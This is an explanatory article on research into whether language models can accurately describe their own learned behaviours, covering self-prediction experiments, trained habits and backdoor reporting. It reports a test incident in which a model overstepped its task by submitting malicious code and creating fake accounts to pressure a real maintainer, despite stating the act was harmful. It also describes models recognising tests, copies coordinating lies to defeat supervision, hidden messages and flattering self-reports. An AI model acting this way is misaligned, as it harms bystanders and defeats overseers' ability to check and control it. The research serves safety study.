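# Owain Evans's group on whether language models can accurately describe their own learned behaviours

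## What it means for a language model to describe itself accurately

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They reply fluently in the first person when someone asks whether they take risks, how sure they are of an answer, or what they would do in some situation. Researchers call such a reply a self-report. Since 2024, Owain Evans, who runs an AI safety research group in Berkeley, California, and his co-authors have been studying whether self-reports can be true when nobody told the model what to say.

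A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set the numbers by running the network over an enormous quantity of writing and adjusting them at each word to make the actual next word slightly more probable. To generate text, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the end and repeats. After this first stage of training, the network can continue any document but is an erratic assistant, so developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Some fine-tuning uses questions paired with good answers. In another common form, people or other models score several candidate answers, and training adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely.

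Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its weights, the numbers used to compute its output, without storing a list of rules that the model can look up later. Researchers measure the model's resulting disposition, meaning how it tends to behave across many situations, by running it. For example, they can test whether a model tends to choose risky bets by offering it a few hundred bets and counting how often it takes the riskier option.

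The usual training never checks a model's statements about itself against the model. In the first stage, the model learns to predict what other authors wrote, which rewards knowledge of human writers more than knowledge of itself. That text also includes a lot about AI, such as science fiction, news stories, product manuals, forum complaints and conversations with older chatbots. Fine-tuning then rewards the model for giving the right name, calling itself helpful and talking about its feelings (or lack of them) in a way the developer approves. A model can learn to call itself honest without learning to be honest, because the two are learned from different examples. In *Looking Inward*, the group's first paper on introspection, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) presume by default that current models' answers about whether they suffer or have unmet desires are a product of the training data.

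### Three questions to ask of a self-report

Accuracy is easiest to check when a model reports on its dispositions, because a researcher can run the model and observe its behaviour. There is no such check for reports about feelings. Accuracy also comes in degrees. Robert Long's *Internal experience machines* (2026), a reading guide to research on AI self-knowledge, cites a 2025 experiment in which models were systematically overconfident about which tasks they could do, but still better than chance at telling the feasible tasks from the others.

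A model can easily describe itself accurately by saying something that is true of nearly any chatbot. So it also matters whether the description is about this model or about AI assistants in general. Researchers can test this by asking the same question of several models that behave differently, or by fine-tuning a single model to change its behaviour, and checking whether the answers change with the behaviour.

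The hardest question is whether a model's report about itself comes from access to its internal states. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly says it is bad at three-digit multiplication. If its training data contained a lot of negative feedback on such problems, anyone with that data could have drawn the same conclusion. If the data contained none, the model may have drawn on something inside itself. Evans's group reserves the word "introspection" for the second case, roughly meaning self-knowledge that comes from internal states and that nobody could derive from the training data. A related term, "privileged access", means having information about oneself that an equally informed outside observer lacks. *Looking Inward* illustrates this with a student, Alice, who sits in class thinking about her unwell grandmother, which her classmates could not discover by watching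 her.

A model's report about itself can be specific to that model without depending on internal access. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is true when GPT-4o produces it and false when almost any other system does. But OpenAI probably put that fact in the fine-tuning examples or in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers.

A language model's description of itself can be true but worth little, because the model may only be repeating what people have written about chatbots in general. In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot whether it tends to ramble, and it replies, "Yes, I often say more than I need to." Someone counts the words in five hundred of its replies and finds that this is true. But the web is full of complaints about long-winded chatbots, and a rival chatbot that learned from the same web gives the same reply, although its answers are short. When the developer later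 fine-tunes the first chatbot to answer in one line, it still says that it often says more than it needs to, which is no longer true.

### Evans and his co-authors

According to his homepage, Evans directs Truthful AI in Berkeley and is affiliated with CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Truthful AI is an independent non-profit. He previously worked at the University of Oxford and the research organisation Ought, according to his profile at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. His better-known earlier projects include TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, and work on the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that go from B to A. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, recommended three grants totalling $443,716 for Evans's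 research on whether models have situational awareness, a term explained below.

The co-authors change from paper to paper. Felix Binder, of UC San Diego and Stanford, and James Chua, of Truthful AI, were joint lead authors of *Looking Inward*. Evans supplied the original idea and supervised. The other authors included Ethan Perez of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Long of Eleos AI, an organisation concerned with the possible welfare of AI systems. Jan Betley is the first author of two papers from early 2025, one on behavioural self-awareness (a model's ability to describe a habit that its training examples never named) and the other on models that become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning.

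Evans's interest in models' self-knowledge predates all of these. In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3, then a leading model, to express in words how uncertain its answers were. According to Long, the skill generalised moderately. It requires a little self-knowledge, because the model has to estimate whether its own answer will be right.

The group next looked at what models can work out from their training data. Suppose one training document says that a firm called Halden makes a chatbot named Piet, and a separate one says that Halden's chatbots answer only in Dutch. A user later asks which language Piet speaks. Neither document is in the prompt, but the model replies "Dutch" without writing out any steps. This is out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts spread through the training data without seeing them in the prompt. Lukas Berglund,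 Evans and six others studied it in *Taken out of Context* (2023). It is relevant to self-knowledge when the model answering is Piet itself. A developer's own documents, or press reports about how it tests its products, can end up in the training data, and a model might combine them to draw conclusions about itself.

The subtitle of that paper refers to measuring situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of itself and its immediate surroundings. This includes what kind of system it is, whether it is being trained, tested or used by the public, and whether people are overseeing it. In 2024 Rudolf Laine, Evans, Betley and six others published the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of questions and tasks that a model can do well only if it has facts about itself, its outputs and the setting in which it runs. A model could learn many of those facts by reading about them. But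 one task, Predict Tokens, is close to the question that *Looking Inward* examined later that year, which was whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model can predict them.

Binder and colleagues distinguish out-of-context reasoning, where a model's conclusion follows from its training data logically or with some probability, from introspection, where it does not. The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply. A model fine-tuned on thousands of risky choices might then describe itself as bold. It may have some access to its new disposition, or the training may have taught it what sort of character makes such choices, and it may be describing that character. Either way, the description is accurate and is about this model, so the answer alone doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

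### What a reliable self-report would be good for

If self-reports were reliable, a developer could learn some things about a model by asking it, which would be faster than having people, sometimes with the help of a second model, study its behaviour and internals. Binder and colleagues are most interested in goals and dispositions that developers did not intend and could not easily have predicted from the training data, such as the vindictive persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. A truthful self-report would have been useful before that chatbot's release. It would be even more useful in cases of emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, because the developer may have checked only the narrow task.

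Self-reports may also matter for moral reasons. Perez and Long proposed in 2023 that researchers might learn to use them as evidence on whether AI systems have morally significant states, through questions such as "Are you suffering now?" People's reports of their own minds are fallible too, but they are still some of the best evidence about human experience. For a model's reports to be similarly good evidence, they would have to depend on its internal states, even on questions where nobody can look up the right answer. Perez and Long therefore propose training models on questions about themselves that researchers can verify, then seeing whether the skill carries over to questions they can't. The proposal depends mainly on this transfer, and an experiment on checkable questions cannot by itself show that it occurs.

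In a 2025 essay that Long summarises, Long's organisation, Eleos AI, wrote that there is no strong independent evidence that language models have welfare-relevant states, and no obvious mechanism that would let them reliably report such states if they had them. Even a model that can introspect might produce a given report in some other way. Eleos still interviews models about their welfare, but treats the answers as one input among many.

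Better self-knowledge could also make a model harder to control. Binder and colleagues describe how a model with detailed knowledge of its own knowledge and tendencies might infer how its developer tests it and adjust its behaviour for the test. Two copies of a model, questioned separately, might tell the same lie because each can work out what the other would answer, which would undermine supervision that relies on finding inconsistencies. A model might even use its peculiar interpretation of words to hide messages to itself in ordinary-looking text. The self-prediction training in *Looking Inward* did not clearly improve such abilities, and the worry concerned models more capable than those of 2024.

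### A gap between word and deed

Such models now exist, and an incident involving one of them shows a difficulty with learning about a model's conduct by asking it questions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code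 to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, but no real-world harm resulted.

During that run Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so it may have been mistaken about who they were. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode offline, using a simulator to invent the responses. They stopped the transcript just before the model submitted the malicious code. Then they edited the summary of earlier work from which the model would resume, adding up to sixteen pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real human unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly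 about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four edits, on average, Mythos 5 stated more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample with all sixteen edits in place. When the researchers also added a section to the summary with the words DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked directly, they stated that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models, all Anthropic's.

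The questions were about the maintainer and the rules of the exercise, and Mythos 5 answered them correctly when the summary contained enough evidence, so this is not strictly a false self-report. But a listener would naturally infer that a model which calls an act harmful is disposed to avoid it, and that inference would be wrong here. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks. They call their evidence for this indirect, since they know little about how Anthropic trained the model.

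Newer Anthropic models attacked less often. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of samples, and the later Opus 5.5 never did. But Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that it might be in a test of whether it acts as its developers intend in 2% of samples, and the newer models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models attacked less because they had better dispositions or because they were better at recognising a test.

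## Can a model predict its own answers better than another model can?

*Looking Inward* (October 2024) tests for privileged access by comparing a model with another model that has learned from the same examples. Under Binder and colleagues' definition, a model M1 knows a fact about itself by introspection if M1 reports the fact correctly when asked and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. M2 may fine-tune on the data or read it in the prompt. The requirement that M2 fail rules out facts that are easy to work out, such as that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6, which most models would report correctly.

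The definition excludes certain sources of knowledge but does not specify how M1 arrives at the fact. Much of the later argument is about whether this definition is enough.

### The experiment

Binder and colleagues asked each model to predict a property of its response to a prompt, such as the response's third letter, whether a number it gave would be even or odd, or whether it would favour the short-term or the long-term option. They checked each prediction against what the model wrote when given the original prompt in a separate run.

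Each model trained on 30,000 such questions from six datasets and was then tested on six datasets it had not seen. The tasks ranged from continuing a sentence to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which is harder when the question asks about a property of the answer. According to the authors' online summary of the paper, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the older GPT-3.5 could reproduce its own answers pretty well but struggled to extract a property from an answer it had not yet written.

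Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own answers from 32.6% to 49.4%. To test whether another model could do as well, the researchers fine-tuned a second model on the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's answers, scored 31.8%, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the gap can't be explained just by one model being better at this sort of question.

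With more training data, M2's accuracy levelled off at 35.2%, still below M1's. But the experiment was slightly looser than the definition, because M2 received examples of M1's behaviour rather than everything M1 had trained on. The researchers assumed that this was roughly equivalent. They also addressed both models as "you", so M2 had to learn that "you" meant another model. In reply to a reader, the researchers accepted that this might have lowered M2's score and said they had not tested it.

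Two further tests make it less likely that the models had only memorised facts about themselves. The first measured calibration, meaning whether a model's predictions have the right probabilities. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it is well calibrated, then when asked for the second letter of its answer it should say "a" 70% of the time (for "cat" or "bat") and "e" 30%. Training had shown the models only their most likely behaviour, but the probabilities of their predictions still roughly followed the spread of their real answers, and more closely than another model's did. The researchers agreed with a critic that the match was imperfect.

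In the other test, the researchers took a model that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it again, this time to answer some prompts as a different language model would. The new examples contained no questions about the model itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the predictions had come from stored facts about the model, they should have kept matching its old behaviour. They shifted towards the new behaviour instead, though an accuracy of 35.4% is not high.

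The skill was narrow. Models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as a story, and the training did not improve their results on other tests of self-knowledge. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user seems to believe. The other model did as well as the model itself, with accuracies of 76.5% and 74.5%. Of these tasks, sycophancy is the closest to what a developer would want to ask about. In the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, Binder and colleagues describe introspective access to facts about oneself as "a specific capability".

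### Is it only two-step reasoning?

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict their own answers by self-simulation. A model asked for the third letter of its response would first compute the response internally, then work out its third letter, and write only that letter. It would have to do this within one forward pass, a single run of the network's calculations from input to next word. That would explain why the models have trouble with stories, since a model cannot compose a whole story in one pass and then examine it.

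Thane, a commenter on the online summary, thought that this mechanism barely counted as introspection. Language models can already name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". Similarly, a model asked "If someone asked you for the next country in this list, what would be the third letter of your response?" could treat the question as "What is the third letter of the next country in this list?" Fine-tuning may have taught it to ignore the "if". M1 would then predict its own answers better than M2 does because M1 is answering nearly the same question twice, and its answers tend to be consistent.

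The researchers agreed with much of this, including that the words "if you were asked" mattered little and that the models were probably reasoning in several steps. But they replied that the facts come from different places in the two cases. Any large model's training data contains both facts about Clinton and his mother, so two capable models would reach the same answer. But nothing in M2's training let it work out what M1 would say, even after thousands of examples. They added that, except for Llama, models showed no clear advantage in predicting themselves before fine-tuning, which is odd if the task is only a rephrased question. Thane replied that a model that hasn't been fine-tuned tries to engage with the hypothetical and confuses itself.

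The reply shows that the correct answers depend on something in M1 that M2 did not learn from M1's recorded behaviour. It doesn't show that M1 represents itself as the one answering, which the definition does not require. One author argued that even the simple strategy can be informative, just as people learn about their own values by imagining themselves at the switch in the trolley problem. On this view, a model learns something about itself when it works out which option it would pick and then notices that this is the more wealth-seeking one.

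### How much the outsider resembles the model

One model might predict another's answers badly just because the two are different sorts of model. Llama 70B and GPT-4o, for example, come from different companies and answer many prompts differently. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to separate the effect of self-knowledge from that of similarity between models. They used 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random values their training started from.

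Their first experiment tested grammar. The researchers took pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of them ungrammatical, and computed which sentence a model assigned the higher probability. They also asked the model which was the better English sentence. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. Models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, but had no additional advantage in predicting themselves. Even within one model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result.

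This doesn't overturn *Looking Inward*. The 21 models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder's models also did poorly without it. The questions were also about probabilities, not about an answer the model was going to give. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might do better. But their criticism of the earlier design holds, because Binder and colleagues did not control for resemblance between M1 and M2 beyond giving them the same fine-tuning data. The missing experiment is one where M2 is nearly identical to M1. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic takes a middle position in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He thinks models do model themselves better than they model others, because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but that this does not demonstrate explicit awareness of their own processing.

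Later studies using the same comparison have found evidence both for and against an advantage in self-prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. Each model judged claims about itself no better than the other model did after training on the same data. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, built a benchmark of questions such as whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. Training raised scores in three model families, but models had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. Qwen could beat Llama at predicting Llama, although one other pair did show a self-prediction advantage.

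*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found evidence to the contrary. It measured how much a model's explanations of its own answers help a separate model predict what the first model will do next. These self-explanations helped more than explanations by outside models, even stronger ones. Part of the benefit may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but self-explanations also helped more for the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning.

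### A stricter meaning of introspection

Even a clear win over a nearly identical model would not satisfy some critics. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) require a model's process for learning about itself to be more reliable than any process an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less. They tested models on their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are, and found that models estimated it no better for themselves than for other models.

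Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that privileged access is necessary for introspection but argue that it isn't sufficient. Every computation in a language model uses its internal states. A model uses them to classify a film review as positive, for example, but nobody concludes from this that it is introspecting about its representation of sentiment. In their strong sense, introspection is a second-order process, a computation whose input is a representation of another computation in the same system. Such a process should use partly separate circuits and make its own kinds of errors, such as attaching the wrong confidence to a right answer. Researchers can't establish this from a model's answers alone, so they would also have to look inside the network.

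Their own experiments show how easily a model's answers about itself can mislead. Other researchers had sorted sentences into classes by a model's internal activity, and the model had learned from examples to predict the classes. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input did about as well. When they used classes unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always naming the most common class. In another test, models could not reliably tell an artificial change to their internal activity from a prompt saying they were obsessed with some topic.

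Singh and colleagues accept that the models in *Looking Inward* have some privileged access. But they object that the researchers had trained the models for the task, so the result doesn't show whether introspection arises by itself, and that the experiments cannot distinguish inspecting an internal state from simulating an answer. Simulation might be good enough for a developer who only wants to know what a model will do, but it would have to work for more than one short answer at a time.

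### From single answers to dispositions

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models know their dispositions. They used nine behavioural evaluations, on topics including sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They tested six small or mid-sized models, plus three leading models both with and without written reasoning, making twelve entries in total. Each evaluation has many conditions. For sycophancy, each condition is an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when the user pushed back. They then asked for predictions of these rates and correlated them with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions perfectly track which conditions bring out the behaviour most, and 0 would mean that they don't track this at all.

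The table gives the average correlation with a model's measured behaviour, depending on who answered, about whom, and with what information.

| Answer used as the prediction | Given only a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | +0.10 | +0.35 |

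Plain self-reports were almost useless for predicting a model's behaviour. Showing models the exact questions helped, but it helped just as much when they were asked about AI agents in general. A model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own (+0.25 against +0.27). The average measured behaviour of the other models, which uses no self-reports, was a better predictor (+0.53). Models did have individual behaviour to report, though how much depended on the test. The researchers estimated that the share of reliable variation peculiar to one model ranged from about 4% on a test of which academic subjects are hard to about 97% on tests of whether an agent follows company policy.

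Naming the model did make its answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than a generic agent's. They estimated it to be higher than the generic agent's on the test of ability, where a high rate is good.

Some of the results are consistent with a little self-knowledge. Answers based on the exact questions added a small amount of information (+0.12) beyond what other models' behaviour predicted, though a model could achieve that without self-knowledge by reading the questions well. The leading models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of the smaller models, but the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. In the long agent tasks, a model saw only the opening situation, so its failure may partly reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction.

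*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a similar result from a 300-item questionnaire about habits peculiar to chatbots, such as needless refusals and disclaimers. The models' scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, though with 25 models even this figure is uncertain.

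None of these models had gone through Binder's training, so Blandfort and Pawar repeated it on four open models with 30,000 questions about single responses. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on kinds of behaviour absent from the training rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and a Qwen model's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the correlation between Llama's self-reported and measured dispositions barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19, and Qwen's went from +0.13 to +0.20. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models directly on records of how often the models gave certain answers. This improved predictions of the trained behaviour but did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. It also changed the trained behaviour itself, so Llama was partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

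Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation, which they label as interpretation, that fits well with self-simulation. The network has to compute its response to a prompt anyway, so fine-tuning only needs to connect a report to information that is already there. A tendency to give in to users one time in five exists only across many prompts, not in any single forward pass, so fine-tuning can at best teach the model to recite a figure. One way to test this would be to show a model all the questions of one kind and ask for its overall rate, then ask it about each question separately and average the predictions. If combining many cases is the obstacle, the averaged predictions should be more accurate.

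## Can a model describe a habit it was trained into but never told about?

Blandfort and Pawar asked models about dispositions they already had, many of them weak or different from one prompt to the next. A habit that a researcher has deliberately trained into a model is easier to ask about, because it is strong and the researcher knows what it is. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), Jan Betley, Evans and four others fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking risks. According to a summary by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), the models could then report the tendency with significant accuracy, although nothing in the prompt hinted at it. The examples showed the behaviour without describing it, so the models can't have been repeating a sentence such as "GPT-4o is risk-seeking" from the fine-tuning data.

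*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this behavioural self-awareness as unreliable in models that haven't been trained to report on themselves.

### From a lottery to the word "risk"

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, studied the effect in three settings from Betley's paper. In the first, models learn to make risky economic decisions. In an invented example, a training item might offer $50 for certain as option A and a coin toss for $100 or nothing as option B, with "B" as the right answer. Both options are worth $50 on average, so the choice depends only on attitude to risk. The next item might be about an investment, with the gamble listed first and "A" as the right answer. No item labels an option as risky. Training on each item makes the gamble's letter slightly more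 probable, and over many items the right answers have only their riskiness in common.

The researcher then opens a new conversation that doesn't mention lotteries and asks, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" The model must reply in one word, without euphemisms. The trained model says "risk". Another question asks for a number from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking).

In the second setting, models learn to write insecure code, such as C programs with memory leaks, and the researcher later asks them whether their code is secure or insecure. In the third, a game called Make Me Say, the model tries to get a chat partner who doesn't know about the game to say a secret word, without saying it first or revealing its aim. Bozoukov and colleagues used the words "ring" and "spring". Afterwards the model had to do tasks such as picking the word it wanted the user to say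 from a list of ten, or naming a film with that word in its title.

### How small a change is enough

Bozoukov and colleagues trained their models with low-rank adapters, small trainable add-ons that leave the original weights alone. A layer of the network multiplies its input x, a list of k numbers, by a table of weights W with d rows and k columns. The adapter adds the product of two much smaller tables, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), so that the layer's output h becomes

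h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

Here α sets the adapter's strength, and r is its rank, a small number that the researcher chooses. Training changes only A and B, so it adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. If a layer has 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, W holds 16 million numbers and a rank-1 adapter holds 8,000.

A rank-1 adapter can move the network's activations, the numbers that pass between layers as the model processes a text, only along one fixed direction. Its matrix A has one row, so multiplying A by x gives a single number. Its matrix B has one column, which is the fixed direction. The single number determines how far the adapter pushes the activations along that direction, and whether it pushes them forwards or backwards. A steering vector is simpler still, because it pushes them in the same direction by the same amount every time.

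The researchers put a rank-1 adapter in a single layer and compared it with rank-32 adapters in every layer. They also tried two steering vectors, one extracted from an adapter's effect on the activations and one trained directly on the examples. The table gives the share of answers counted as self-aware.

| What the researchers added to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
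|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Steering vector extracted from an adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A single direction was nearly as good as the large adapters, except in the word game. The rank-1 figures are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer worked best.

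The directions for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between -0.27 and 0.19. Steering with the direction for one habit produced self-aware answers about the other only 10% to 22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that a model may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different contexts, without any unified awareness of itself.

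The low similarity is weak evidence for this, because Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that, on a related task, even repeated training runs with the same target gave quite different vectors. The better evidence is that one habit's vector does not work for the other. But both results are about what training adds to the network, and the network might still use one mechanism to turn many different vectors into self-descriptions.

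### A common cause

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why learning to pick gambles would make a model output the word "risk". They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with an adapter in one layer and recorded what the adapter added to the activations. It pushed them along nearly the same line whether the input was a training item or a passage about Nelson chasing the French fleet before Trafalgar. For a model trained to play safe, they looked up which words this direction boosted most. The top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering", the seemingly unrelated "clarinet", and words for reduction in several other languages.

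They suggest, in what they call a fuzzy hypothesis, that the original model already represents general concepts such as risk and uses them in many tasks. Training on lotteries finds a direction that activates the concept, because this produces the right answers, and the concept then also affects the answer to "risk or safety?". The model's choices and its self-description would have a common cause. The self-report would be true, and would have been different if the training had favoured safety, but the model would not have needed to inspect its choices or its weights.

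*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) calls this common-cause coupling and distinguishes it from priming, where a model acts in line with its self-description because the description is still in the prompt. Priming can't explain the lottery result, because the choices and the questions are in separate conversations.

If this explanation is right, a vector that activates the concept of risk might make the model say "risk" about anyone. A simple control would be to ask the steered model whether a retired schoolteacher prefers risk or safety, and then ask the same about a rival chatbot. If those answers shifted as much as the model's answers about itself, the self-report would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

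Lindsey interprets the same evidence differently in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He writes that Betley's result requires privileged access. Because a steering vector alone can produce the result, he suggests that the mechanism is partly introspective. He compares the result to his own experiments, in which researchers inject a concept into a model's activations and ask whether it notices.

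But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study of such injections, separates noticing an injected concept from naming it. If someone adds a "bread" direction late in the network, the model can unsurprisingly output "bread". Noticing the injection requires checking whether the model's internal state fits the rest of the text, and this uses largely different parts of the network from naming. Answering "risk" is more like naming the bread. To test noticing, one could ask the model whether anyone had changed its attitude to risk, without suggesting that someone had.

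The lottery result also does not meet Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection, because an outside model that read the training items could easily work out that a model trained on them would prefer risk.

Self-reports and behaviour may not always share a common cause, either. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked for directions that change both what a model says about risk and what it does. They tested four small open models with two questionnaires and two psychology games in which a player decides how much risk to take. Directions built from descriptions of people's personalities, including their appetite for risk, clearly changed self-reports in 31 of 40 tests but changed behaviour in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16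 tests but had only weak, inconsistent effects on self-reports. Adding one direction of each kind, with opposite signs, made a model describe itself as cautious while playing riskily, or the reverse, in 69% to 89% of such combinations.

These results don't contradict Wang's. Kocielnik and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on gambles, and a direction built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. Training on many kinds of gamble may produce something more general. But a developer can't assume that the same thing drives a model's words and its actions. A model that starts to describe itself as more cautious may still take the same risks as before.

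### Preferences with numbers attached

A model can be right about "risk or safety?" half the time by guessing. Plunkett and colleagues asked for much more detail. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters, each shopping for something different. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight w between -100 and 100, and Macbeth always took the option with the higher value of

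w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

where o₁ to o₅ are the option's scores on the five attributes. Macbeth was therefore as likely to hate high ceilings as to love them. The models saw 50 choices by each character and never saw the weights.

The researchers used new choices to work out which weights each model was using. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine being Macbeth and report how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' answers correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and -0.01, so general knowledge about condos explains very little of the match.

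Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. For new characters whose preferences had not been trained into the models, it raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

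One constant direction can't encode 500 separate weights, so the simplest common-cause explanation doesn't account for this experiment. A version with a separate direction for each character might account for it. Wang and colleagues also studied models trained on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function with a meaningless codename. These models could then describe the function, and adding a vector at the codename alone was enough to produce this ability. "Macbeth" may work like such a codename, for a function with five coefficients. Reporting his weights would then be out-of-context reasoning about Macbeth and wouldn't require self-knowledge.

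Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect. They say that fine-tuning on the choices may, as a side effect, have disposed the models to report the weights correctly. Singh and colleagues credit the study with strong controls, but also note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. The improvement on untrained preferences suggests that the models learned something more general than a list of weights. But such preferences probably follow common sense, so it would help to know how well a second model could guess them after the same training.

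### Habits that are usually absent

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Developers would especially like models to report backdoors, because ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger. A model could usefully report that its behaviour depends on something in the prompt, what the hidden behaviour is, or what triggers it. Long writes in *Internal experience machines* that Betley's models could recognise backdoor-like behaviours. But Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write in *From Poisoned to Aware* that Betley's paper found that models could not name their triggers after ordinary fine-tuning.

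The common-cause explanation suggests why it is hard for a model to report a backdoor. Suppose a model gambles when a trigger is present and plays safe otherwise. If a researcher asks about its habits without using the trigger, the model is in its cautious state and nothing activates the concept of risk. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma this way, and it learned the choices almost perfectly, including on examples it had not seen. But it was worse than the original model at reporting the backdoor. Betley's group had better results on this test, so the failure isn't universal.

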